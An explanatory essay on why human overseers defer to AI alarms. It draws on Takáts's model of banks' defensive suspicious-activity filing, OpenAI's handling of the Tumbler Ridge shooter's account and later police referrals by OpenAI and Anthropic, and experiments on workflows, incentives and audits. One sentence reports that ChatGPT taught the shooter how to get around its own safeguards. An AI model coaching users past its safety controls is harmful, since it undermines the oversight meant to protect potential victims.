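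### What banks have to report

A US bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers know the rule and split large deposits into smaller ones, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The rules leave "suspicious" vague on purpose, because launderers would adapt to a precise definition. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a US government agency, which forwards them to investigators.

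Takáts lists fines of $50 million for AmSouth Bank, $25 million for Riggs Bank and $24 million for Arab Bank. Regulators officially fine a bank for having poor procedures, but in practice they judge the procedures by whether the bank reported transactions that later turned out to be suspicious. Nobody second-guesses a report on an innocent customer, such as the one on Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

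Filing a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, while failing to report a suspicious transaction can lead to a fine in the millions. Reporting is therefore the safe choice when an officer is unsure about a transaction.

### How higher fines can make reports useless

In Takáts's model, a bank first decides whether to pay to monitor a transaction. If it does, it learns whether the transaction looks suspicious or clean, though either signal can be wrong. It then decides whether to file a report. The authorities see only whether the bank filed, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows about a customer. They choose how hard to investigate, and they fine the bank if they find laundering it didn't report.

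The model does not include AI, but the running example fits it unchanged if the 1,160 alarms are treated as flagged transactions. Of these, 180 are laundering. The bank's staff see 340 of the 1,160 as suspicious and the other 820 as clean.

If the bank reports only the 340, the authorities can concentrate on them. Suppose that, given the cost of investigating, their best policy is to uncover the truth about 85% of the reported transactions and 9% of the others. They then catch about 125 of the 180 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,160, a report no longer distinguishes one transaction from another, and the authorities' best policy is to uncover the truth about 31% of them. That is about 360 transactions, the same number as before, but they catch only 56 launderers. They would catch just as many if the bank reported nothing. (Concentrated investigations cost more in the model, because costs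 rise steeply with the chance of finding the truth, but the extra prosecutions are worth it.)

The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose filing a report costs the bank 1 unit and monitoring a transaction costs half a unit. A transaction that looks clean has a 4.4% chance of being laundering, and if it is and the bank doesn't report it, there is a 9% chance that the authorities find out. The bank is therefore fined for about one in 259 of the clean-looking transactions it doesn't report, so reporting them is worthwhile when the fine exceeds 259 units.

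| Fine for a launderer the bank did not report | What the bank does | Launderers caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far below 73 units | Doesn't monitor and reports nothing | 56 |
| 73 to 259 units | Reports the 340 that look suspicious | 125 |
| Above 259 units | Reports all 1,160 | 56 |

The highest fines are worse than no fines, because the bank pays for monitoring and for 1,160 reports from which the authorities learn nothing. Takáts (2011) concludes that more reports can mean less information, in the journal version of the paper.

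In the earlier examples, an overseer who confirmed every alarm at least caught every threat among the flagged cases, because confirming an alarm meant acting on it. A bank that files a report is only asking someone else to act, and that person has limited time. Each needless report makes all the others less useful, including those about real launderers. The same thing could happen in a hospital if radiologists sent every flagged scan to one busy specialist.

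### Takáts's remedies

Takáts recommends lower fines because a bank in this model is an honest informant, and a heavier fine only distorts what it tells the authorities. The usual argument for very heavy fines, that they deter crime, doesn't apply to such a bank.

Lower fines aren't always enough. In the example, if monitoring costs more than about 2.5 times as much as filing, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which gives them a reason to leave out transactions that look clean.

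Less obviously, the analysis implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Authorities investigate more when the harm is greater, including transactions that no bank reported. A bank that doesn't report is then more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine has the same effect. If laundering became 10% more harmful in the example, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would drop from 259 units to about 236. Takáts therefore considers it an understandable mistake that fines rose after the Patriot Act, the US counterterrorism law of 2001.

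### Whether banks really cry wolf

In the ten years before Takáts's 2006 paper, US fines and the number of reports both rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same, and regulators had begun to complain about "defensive filing". Takáts's model predicts this pattern when fines are too high, but prosecutions also depend on budgets and on prosecutors' priorities, which may have changed after the attacks of September 2001.

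Italian evidence points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used data from the Bank of Italy and Italy's anti-money-laundering authority to follow banks before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities took further action against them. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

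The two findings are compatible, because in the model pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit, and Italian banks may have been below that limit. An inspector can also see how carefully a bank monitors its customers, whereas a fine for a missed launderer depends on the outcome of one case.

### The alarm about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The company confirmed that staff had considered doing so and concluded that the conversations did not warrant it (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026).

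*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, cites press reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations and that some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

The German broadcaster DW reports that on 10 February 2026, the user killed their mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then died by suicide.

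OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. OpenAI had also considered the harm of false alarms. According to Edelson, it told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

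This case shows that fear of blame does not always make overseers defer. The alarm was of a rare and grave kind that should be hardest to dismiss, and the reviewers banned the account. But they followed their own judgement, or their leaders', in not calling the police.

The written criteria may have made it easier not to call the police. A rule that calls for a referral only when planning is imminent could protect a reviewer from blame, much as Kentucky's recommendation to release may have protected judges. Not calling was also the default, since a referral required a deliberate step. The public record doesn't show how much blame the reviewers expected, so we can't tell which of these factors mattered.

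One case can't show how often reviewers dismiss such alarms either. The public learned about this one only because it ended in a massacre.

### The blame and the new criteria

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. The province sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its failure to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province filed the suit in California and that its attorney general accused the company of withholding the shooter's conversations from the provincial government.

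Some of the blame is unrelated to the dismissed alarm. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a US journalist obtained some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. Reporting more users to the police would not address that complaint.

O'Leary's letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, described looser criteria for referrals. OpenAI could now refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time, if there might still be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered the account today. The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, which ministers had asked for, and regular reviews of the automated systems' sensitivity.

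Blame for the shooting can't explain the whole change. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which puts it before the attack. The promises to Canada came afterwards and, according to the letter, were made in response to a meeting with ministers that week.

Under the new policy, reviewers may still dismiss a flag as low risk or send it on for deeper investigation, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The company notifies the police only if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

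In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, blame lowers the threshold only of the person who expects it. At OpenAI, pressure on the company came with a change in the criteria that all reviewers apply, including those who don't fear blame. If the new criteria are too loose, reviewers will refer too many people even when they follow the rules correctly, and a study that looked only for fear of blame among reviewers would miss the problem.

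### The people OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest or were mistaken.

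At least one referral led to a conviction. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described a plan to wait for her in a gym's car park and shoot her if she rejected him. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, although his lawyer said he had never owned a gun.

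A Brazilian case is still in dispute. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries BBC reporting, describes a 36-year-old farmer who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police say he planned to kill his eight-year-old son. They arrested him on 19 June, after receiving OpenAI's report through the FBI and Brazil's justice ministry. At his home they found bottles of unidentified substances and a rope with a noose, and a senior officer said everything in the report had proved correct.

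The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. When the BBC reported the case in September, prosecutors had not charged him, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy. Rijo adds that, according to the lawyer, OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context to judge the threat than the company's reviewers had.

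Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users. In September 2026, a Florida woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and later mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". According to an arrest report cited in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its staff reviewed them before contacting the police. Anthropic has not confirmed that account. Prosecutors can charge such messages as a crime in themselves, and the woman faces a felony charge for a written threat, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). The sheriff said the woman told officers she used the chatbot like a diary.

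None of these cases has been shown to be a false alarm, but that is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because someone the police visit and then leave alone has little reason to tell a newspaper.

### Over-correction or overdue repair

Whether OpenAI's new criteria are too loose depends on how likely a threat has to be before a referral does more good than harm. The formula for the decision threshold needs one change here, because a referral doesn't always prevent an attack. If s is the share of attacks that a referral would prevent, then

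threshold = cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + s × cost of an attack)

Suppose a needless referral means an unpleasant visit from the police, an attack does 1,000 times as much harm, and a referral prevents one attack in four. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 251, or 0.4%. If a needless referral instead tends to mean weeks in custody, an attack might do only 100 times as much harm as a needless referral, and the threshold would be 3.8%. (These figures are invented, and reasonable people would choose very different ones.)

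Takáts's argument also applies to s. If police receive more referrals than they can follow up, each one is less likely to prevent anything, and the threshold rises. Two referrals a day are probably manageable. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If violence referrals approached that rate, police would have to choose which ones to ignore.

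The new criteria should be judged by the share of added referrals that turn out to be real, because the share of all referrals would be misleading. Suppose the old criteria would have produced 50 referrals, 20 of them about real threats, and the new criteria produce 200, of which 24 are real. The overall share is 12%, which seems to justify the change. But only four of the 150 added referrals are real, or 2.7%. That would justify the change if the threshold is 0.4%, but not if it is 3.8%.

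The publicised successes don't help settle this. The Florida analyst named a victim, a method and a deadline, so the stricter criteria would probably have caught him too. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account shows only that the new criteria cover one account whose owner went on to kill, not how many harmless users they also cover.

Better evidence may already exist in OpenAI's files. Before it changed its referral criteria, the company banned users for violent conversations without telling the police. It could ask reviewers to apply the new criteria to those conversations, without telling them what happened later, and pick out the accounts they would now refer. Researchers could then check court records to see how many of those users later committed serious violence. Because OpenAI had not referred these users, its referrals could not have made false alarms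 look like prevented attacks.

The sample would have to be large. If 0.4% of such users go on to attack someone, 500 accounts would contain two attackers on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Several AI companies would probably have to pool their records, and many accounts have no reliable name attached.

For current referrals, OpenAI could ask the police what they found in each case, such as a weapon or a written plan, and publish how many people the police detained and later cleared. It has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The first edition will cover July to December 2026, but according to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. It also has not said that it will report how many referrals were wrong.

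## Workflows and incentives that protect independent judgement

Fear of blame, too much trust in the AI and the effort of reading cases can all lead overseers to confirm alarms they should dismiss. Employers and software designers can address all three causes without a change in the law, by changing the order in which overseers see information, what overseers earn or have to explain, or the alarm itself. Researchers have tested most of these designs, but the tests measure different outcomes. A workflow that reduces the blame for a miss may not improve accuracy, and one that makes overseers disagree with the AI more often may make them disagree when it is right.

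### Reading the case before seeing the alarm

In a read-first workflow, the overseer records a judgement before seeing the AI's output, then makes a final decision. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the earlier mock-jury experiments on missed bleeds, tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently for working in this order. *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

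In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read a case in which an AI correctly flagged a bleed on a patient's head scan but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag. In the first version, 74.7% of jurors faulted the radiologist, compared with 52.9% in the second. Given the number of jurors, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

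In the team's earlier experiment, 56.3% of jurors sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. Reading the case before seeing the AI's flag therefore seems to remove most or all of the extra blame that the flag creates, though comparing separate experiments is risky. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

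Suppose the overseer in the running example faces a penalty of 18 units for each miss, and reading first reduces that penalty in proportion to the jurors' verdicts. The penalty would then fall to about 12.7 units, just below the 12.8 units at which an overseer who is right 80% of the time would confirm every alarm. An overseer with graded impressions would dismiss about 507 alarms instead of 454, and the real cost would fall from 592 units to 560. With no penalty, the cost would be 494 units, so about two-thirds of the harm from unequal blame would remain.

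The two radiologists in the story differed both in when they first read the scan and in how many times they read it. Jurors may have given credit just for the second reading. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would show whether the order matters.

Bernstein's experiment measured blame, not diagnostic accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers presume reading first would also make radiologists more accurate. Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that testing this would require radiologists to read the same cases under different workflows.

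In a small experiment of roughly this kind, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022, *Who Goes First?*) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it. About half of the AI's flags were correct. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first.

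Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to agree most, the radiologists who read first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with members of the public, which gave mixed results too. One found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first, another found a slight gain in accuracy, and a third found no effect.

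Nobody could sue the veterinary radiologists, so the difference in agreement probably came from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The difference almost disappeared for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups reported it 67% and 65% of the time. People may check serious findings carefully whether or not they see the AI's answer first. If so, having them read before seeing it would help least with the findings that are most harmful to miss.

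Recording a judgement can also anchor people to their own mistakes. *Who Goes First?* gives some reason to worry, because the radiologists who read first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them, although the AI alone was more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a workflow in which accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see a language model's answer. It leaves open whether the first estimate protects people from bad advice or makes them cling to an error.

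Bernstein expects two readings to take longer than one, but the veterinary radiologists in the other study averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. Individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

Reading a case before seeing the AI's verdict adds little work only if the overseer already reads every case, as radiologists do. The overseer in the running example sees only the 1,160 flagged cases, so they know the AI's verdict as soon as a case arrives. To hide it, the organisation would have to mix in unflagged cases. Adding one unflagged case for every flagged case would double the reading, and including all 10,000 cases would multiply it by more than eight.

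### Reminders of responsibility

After recording a first judgement, the overseer still has to decide what to do if the AI disagrees. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether reminders of who is responsible help with this decision. The 96 licensed physicians in the study diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. After making each diagnosis, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if the two differed.

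Before starting, physicians in three of the four groups read a statement about how they and the AI's developers shared responsibility. In one of these groups, the software also gave cues about responsibility whenever the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No statement (control group) | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility for the physician | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
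| Cues at points of disagreement | 71.7% |

Physicians who saw the cues got about 1.25 more diagnoses right out of ten than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1). Sharing responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy compared with the control group, but the difference could be due to chance. Making physicians fully responsible had almost no effect. This fits the earlier calculation in which heavier blame for both kinds of error leaves the decision threshold unchanged, but it is not evidence that the added responsibility made physicians work harder.

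Physicians who saw the cues agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did. So did the physicians who shared responsibility equally, but they had the lowest final accuracy. The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the cues must have helped physicians choose better revisions. A hospital that counted only how often its doctors disagreed with the AI would have missed this benefit.

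Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Liu and Wu preregistered their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor considered the risk of bias low but still advised readers to be careful. The trial also did not test a neutral reminder, such as "check this case again", which might have worked just as well.

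The trial measured accuracy and agreement, but the physicians knew that the patients were invented and that nobody could sue them, so it can't show how the cues would affect someone who fears blame. If that person took a cue as a warning about liability, they might be more likely to confirm an alarm. Liu and Wu add that people may stop noticing the cues over time, and in the running example an overseer who read each case honestly would see 820 cues.

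### Paying people to think for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* supplied the earlier argument that a rational person may accept a less accurate AI to save effort. The same paper proposes a remedy, which is a bonus for each case that the person solves correctly without accepting the AI's answer. With the bonus, a person should accept the AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance + (bonus × own chance − effort) ÷ (reward + penalty)

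People are rewarded for a correct answer and penalised for a wrong one. Without a bonus, the effort of solving a case tilts their choice towards the AI. The tilt disappears when the bonus equals that effort divided by the person's own chance of being right. If solving a case takes 0.2 units of effort and the person is right 80% of the time, the bonus should be 0.25 units.

To test the idea, the researchers paid 180 people to identify what distorted photographs showed. Participants had five minutes for up to 30 images. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or opened another screen to choose one themselves. The researchers divided them equally among three payment schemes, each with the same maximum payout of £1.80:

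| Scheme | Pay per correct answer | Bonus for solving it oneself | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only if the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, but the flat bonus did not improve accuracy. Many participants used the flat bonus to earn money without thinking. When people on the flat bonus chose to solve an image themselves, they gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% on standard pay and 32% on the targeted bonus. One participant said they would tend to solve an image themselves for the bonus even if the AI was right.

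The targeted bonus raised accuracy most on images that humans tended to get right and the AI got wrong, from 49.9% to 57.3%. The researchers report that its overall gain in accuracy is statistically significant. But the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two groups of 60 people, so the statistical weighting probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The fall in acceptance is far too large to be due to chance.

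The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Participants finished 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 on standard pay, and reported a heavier mental load. Multiplying average images finished by average accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without it. An employer who cares about errors per case might accept that loss, but one with a growing queue might not.

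Participants lost the same amount from either kind of mistake, so the experiment tested a remedy for lack of effort, not for unequal blame. A similar payment could offset blame too. In the running example, an overseer with a penalty of 18 who sees a clear reading expects to lose 0.23 units more by dismissing the alarm than by confirming it. A bonus of about 0.24 units for each correct dismissal would make up the difference. However, the organisation could pay it only if it found out which dismissals were correct, and paying judges or doctors this way might be unacceptable for other reasons.

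### Answering for how one decided

Process accountability means judging overseers on how they decided rather than on how things turned out. In the running example, a radiologist who examined the scan, noted the calcium and dismissed the alarm would be judged to have done the job well, and would not be penalised if the patient turned out to have a bleed. The radiologist would instead be penalised for not reading the case, even after confirming an alarm that proved correct.

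In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to explain their judgements to someone. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn about it before they make up their minds, because those who learn about it afterwards mostly look for ways to defend what they decided. They must also not know the audience's views, because otherwise they tend to agree with them. The audience must be well informed and care about both accuracy and how people reached their answers.

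Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick applied this research to machines in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants in a simulated flight task had an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. They made fewer of the errors that come from relying on the aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is evidence about errors, not blame, and it isn't a pure test of process accountability because accuracy is judged by results.

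Later evidence suggests that accountability can also make people rely on an AI too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to overruling a random 14% of the recommendations that other workers accepted. Wanting to look independent gives workers no particular reason to reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

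In Kremer's laboratory experiment, by contrast, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who overrode an algorithm, and those people learned to follow it. The two results fit Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that people shift their judgements towards what they believe their audience wants. Radiologists may therefore override an AI needlessly if their hospital says it admires independence, or defer to it if the hospital praises it. Process accountability works only if the reviewer asks what the radiologist saw and why it mattered, without showing a preference for following or overriding the AI.

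Reviewers also find it hard to ignore the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people who evaluate judges are supposed to assess the reasoning in a judge's written opinions, but often know more about how the case turned out than the judge did. That knowledge may affect how sound the reasoning looks. An organisation could reduce this problem by giving reviewers the case file as it stood on the day of the decision.

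A rule that requires written reasons only for dismissals pushes overseers towards confirming, as the earlier calculation about paperwork showed. If confirming also requires a reason, the extra work is the same for both decisions and doesn't favour either. In the randomised experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students in one group have to briefly justify each AI writing suggestion they accept or reject. Requiring reasons for both decisions takes more time. An overseer who follows their own reading would have to write 1,160 explanations, one for every alarm, instead of 820 for dismissals alone.

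### Silence in doubtful cases

The other designs are meant to change how the overseer responds to the alarm. McLaughlin and Spiess instead consider changing the alarm itself, so that the AI makes no recommendation when it is unsure. Since the extra penalty in their model applies only to errors made against a recommendation, an overseer who receives none can use the correct threshold. The overseer also learns from the lack of a recommendation that the risk is somewhere in the middle.

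Suppose the AI in the running example divides its 1,160 flagged cases by how suspicious they are. If its scores follow bell curves, the 390 most suspicious cases contain about 145 threats, and the other 770 contain about 35. Among the 390, even a case that looks clear to the overseer has a 13% chance of being a threat, so the overseer should confirm all of these alarms. Among the 770, a clear reading lowers the chance to 1.2%, so the overseer should follow their own reading. The AI could present the 770 doubtful cases as weak alarms or make no recommendation about them. The total real cost would be:

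| What the AI shows | No penalty | Penalty of 18 | Penalty of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same alarm for all 1,160 cases | 520 | 980 | 980 |
| Strong and weak alarms | 455 | 455 | 980 |
| Strong alarms, and no recommendation in doubtful cases | 455 | 455 | 455 |

With a penalty of 18 units, labelling the alarms works as well as silence, because a 1.2% chance of a threat is below even the frightened overseer's threshold of 3.6%. Silence is better than labelling only when the penalty exceeds about 75 units. Below that, the gain comes from telling the overseer how suspicious each case is, which many systems could do by showing a score.

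A doctor may treat a high score as a recommendation to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding scores in the middle range can then improve decisions, even though it discards information and an overseer who did not fear blame would only do worse without it. They also prove that an AI with a neutral option can always be set up so that the human and the AI together do at least as well as either would alone.

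All of this depends on people treating a missing label or score as neutral. If the AI normally labels harmless cases "clear", a lawyer could argue that a missing label was itself a warning. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that expecting no penalty may be unrealistic if a withheld score suggests an especially high or low risk.

Silence also affects how people respond when the AI does give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two of the eight.

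Among those who rated their own financial skills highly, withholding earlier advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though the drop could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to the lower mental effort of comparing fewer recommendations with their own judgement.

In the running example, this response would be useful because the overseer should confirm all the strong alarms. But it shows that silence does not make people more independent in general. Part of the effect may also come from the comparison group, where, in place of the two silences, the AI recommended an equally good alternative to some people who had already chosen well. This may have irritated the confident ones. The experiment measured how often people accepted advice, and nobody faced blame for rejecting it.

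### Alarms that only ask for attention

An alarm can also flag a decision without recommending an action. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that compared action signals, which recommend what to do, with attention signals, which only mark a decision as important. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

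Action signals, which revealed the move, and attention signals both improved play. Action signals helped more at the moment they appeared, but players then took longer and made more mistakes on the following moves. One player admitted to getting "lazy" and trusting the signals without calculating. Attention signals made players slow down and think, and their later moves improved as well. For expert players, attention signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, while weaker players got less.

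The chess AI was extremely accurate and never raised a false alarm, so the experiment measured the quality of players' decisions and the effort behind them, but not whether players would reject bad advice. Players also learn quickly whether a move was bad, unlike a judge who jails someone harmless.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an attention signal could also reduce blame, because a radiologist who looks closely and sees no bleed has followed the AI's only recommendation, which was to look closely. Jurors may not accept this reasoning. Software that flags head scans already does little more than direct attention to them, yet Bernstein's jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed a flagged bleed. Changing the wording of the alert may therefore improve radiologists' effort without removing the penalty.

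Attention signals also need time to work. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs an instruction to turn rather than advice to think carefully. A radiologist usually has minutes to respond to an alarm about a brain bleed, and a bail judge may have only a short phone call.

### Matching the design to the cause

The designs differ in what they cost and in which cause of deference they address:

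| Design | Main cause addressed | What researchers measured | Cost in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-first workflow | Blame and trust | Blame, agreement and accuracy, in separate studies | Small if overseers already read every case, otherwise large |
| Responsibility cues | Effort, perhaps trust | Accuracy and agreement | A prompt at each disagreement |
| Targeted bonus | Effort | Agreement and accuracy | About 7% fewer cases finished |
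| Process accountability | Blame and effort | Errors and agreement | Explanations and reviews |
| Withheld recommendations | Blame | Agreement (the effect on blame is theoretical) | Little or none |
| Attention signals | Effort | Quality of decisions | Slower decisions |

None of these experiments varied how heavily people were blamed for a miss and then measured whether the design made them dismiss more false alarms. With a modest change to existing studies, researchers could charge some participants extra for each miss that follows a dismissed alarm, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and give half of them a read-first workflow. If reading first helps only by reducing anchoring, participants who face the extra charge should still confirm alarms they had just recorded as false.

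An organisation that records first judgements can use them to work out which remedy its overseers need. Suppose an overseer in the running example confirms all 1,160 alarms. If their first judgements were "clear" in about 820 of those cases, and were right as often as expected, they are reading carefully and then changing their answers. A bonus for effort would be wasted, and asking for a probability after they see the alarm would help show whether the cause is blame or trust. If the first judgements are no better than guesses, the overseer either isn't reading the cases or can't tell which are threats, and removing the blame for misses would not make their decisions more accurate.

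## Liability rules and audits that count both kinds of error

Most of the workflow designs leave in place the penalty that makes dismissing an alarm risky. Courts, employers and legislators can reduce that penalty or add a matching one for false alarms. In the running example, an overseer who expects 18 units of blame for a miss acts whenever the chance of a threat is above 3.6%. Suppose they also lose 2 units for each false alarm they confirm. A miss then costs them 9 + 18 = 27 units and a confirmed false alarm costs 1 + 2 = 3, so

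threshold = 3 ÷ (3 + 27) = 10%

which is the same as with no penalties at all. The penalties have to be in the same ratio as the real costs, here nine to one. Penalties of 90 and 10 would give the same threshold.

The ratio doesn't have to be exact. For an overseer with graded impressions who faces a penalty of 18 for each miss, the results are:

| Penalty for each false alarm confirmed | Decision threshold | Alarms dismissed | Real cost |
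| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.6% | 454 | 592 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 621 | 509 |
| 2 | 10% | 715 | 494 |
| 4 | 15.6% | 822 | 521 |

A penalty half the correct size removes about 85% of the extra harm, and one twice the correct size is still much better than none.

These figures assume that someone discovers every false alarm. If audits find only one in ten, the overseer's penalty for each one they find has to be 20 units instead of 2, just as Shavell's injurers had to pay more than the harm when some of them escaped suit. A radiologist would then be penalized more for sending a healthy patient for a needless scan than for missing a bleed, which few employers could defend. Employers would do better to audit more cases or reduce the blame for misses. If the penalty for a miss fell to 4.5 units, the matching penalty for a false alarm would be 0.5, or 5 if audits still found only one in ten.

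Balanced penalties also fall on people who do their job well. An overseer who is right 80% of the time and follows their own reading still makes 36 misses and confirms 196 false alarms, so they would lose 1,040 units in penalties. An employer could add the same amount to the overseer's basic pay without changing the incentives.

### Random audits

An organisation that reviews only dismissed alarms makes the imbalance worse, because it finds misses that nobody had complained about but none of the false alarms that overseers confirmed. A fair audit draws cases at random from both confirmed and dismissed alarms.

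Auditors can use a small sample to check whether an overseer is reading the cases. Counting dismissals exposes an overseer who confirms all 1,160 alarms, but not one who dismisses 820 of them at random to look independent. Of the alarms a careful overseer confirms, 58% are false, compared with 84.5% for the random dismisser. If auditors check 30 confirmed alarms and investigate anyone with 22 or more false ones, they will catch about 97% of random dismissers and wrongly suspect about 6% of careful overseers.

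The main difficulty is finding out which alarms were false. A hospital can look at the follow-up scan, but a court can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It could ask a second judge to read the file without the recommendation, but that would measure disagreement rather than error. Comparing lenient and strict judges, as Angelova and colleagues did, estimates the errors across a whole group of defendants but can't identify the individual mistakes a court would have to prove to impose a penalty.

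### Planted test cases

Airport security software can insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and then show the screener whether they noticed. The employer knows the right answer in advance, so it can measure performance without waiting for a disaster.

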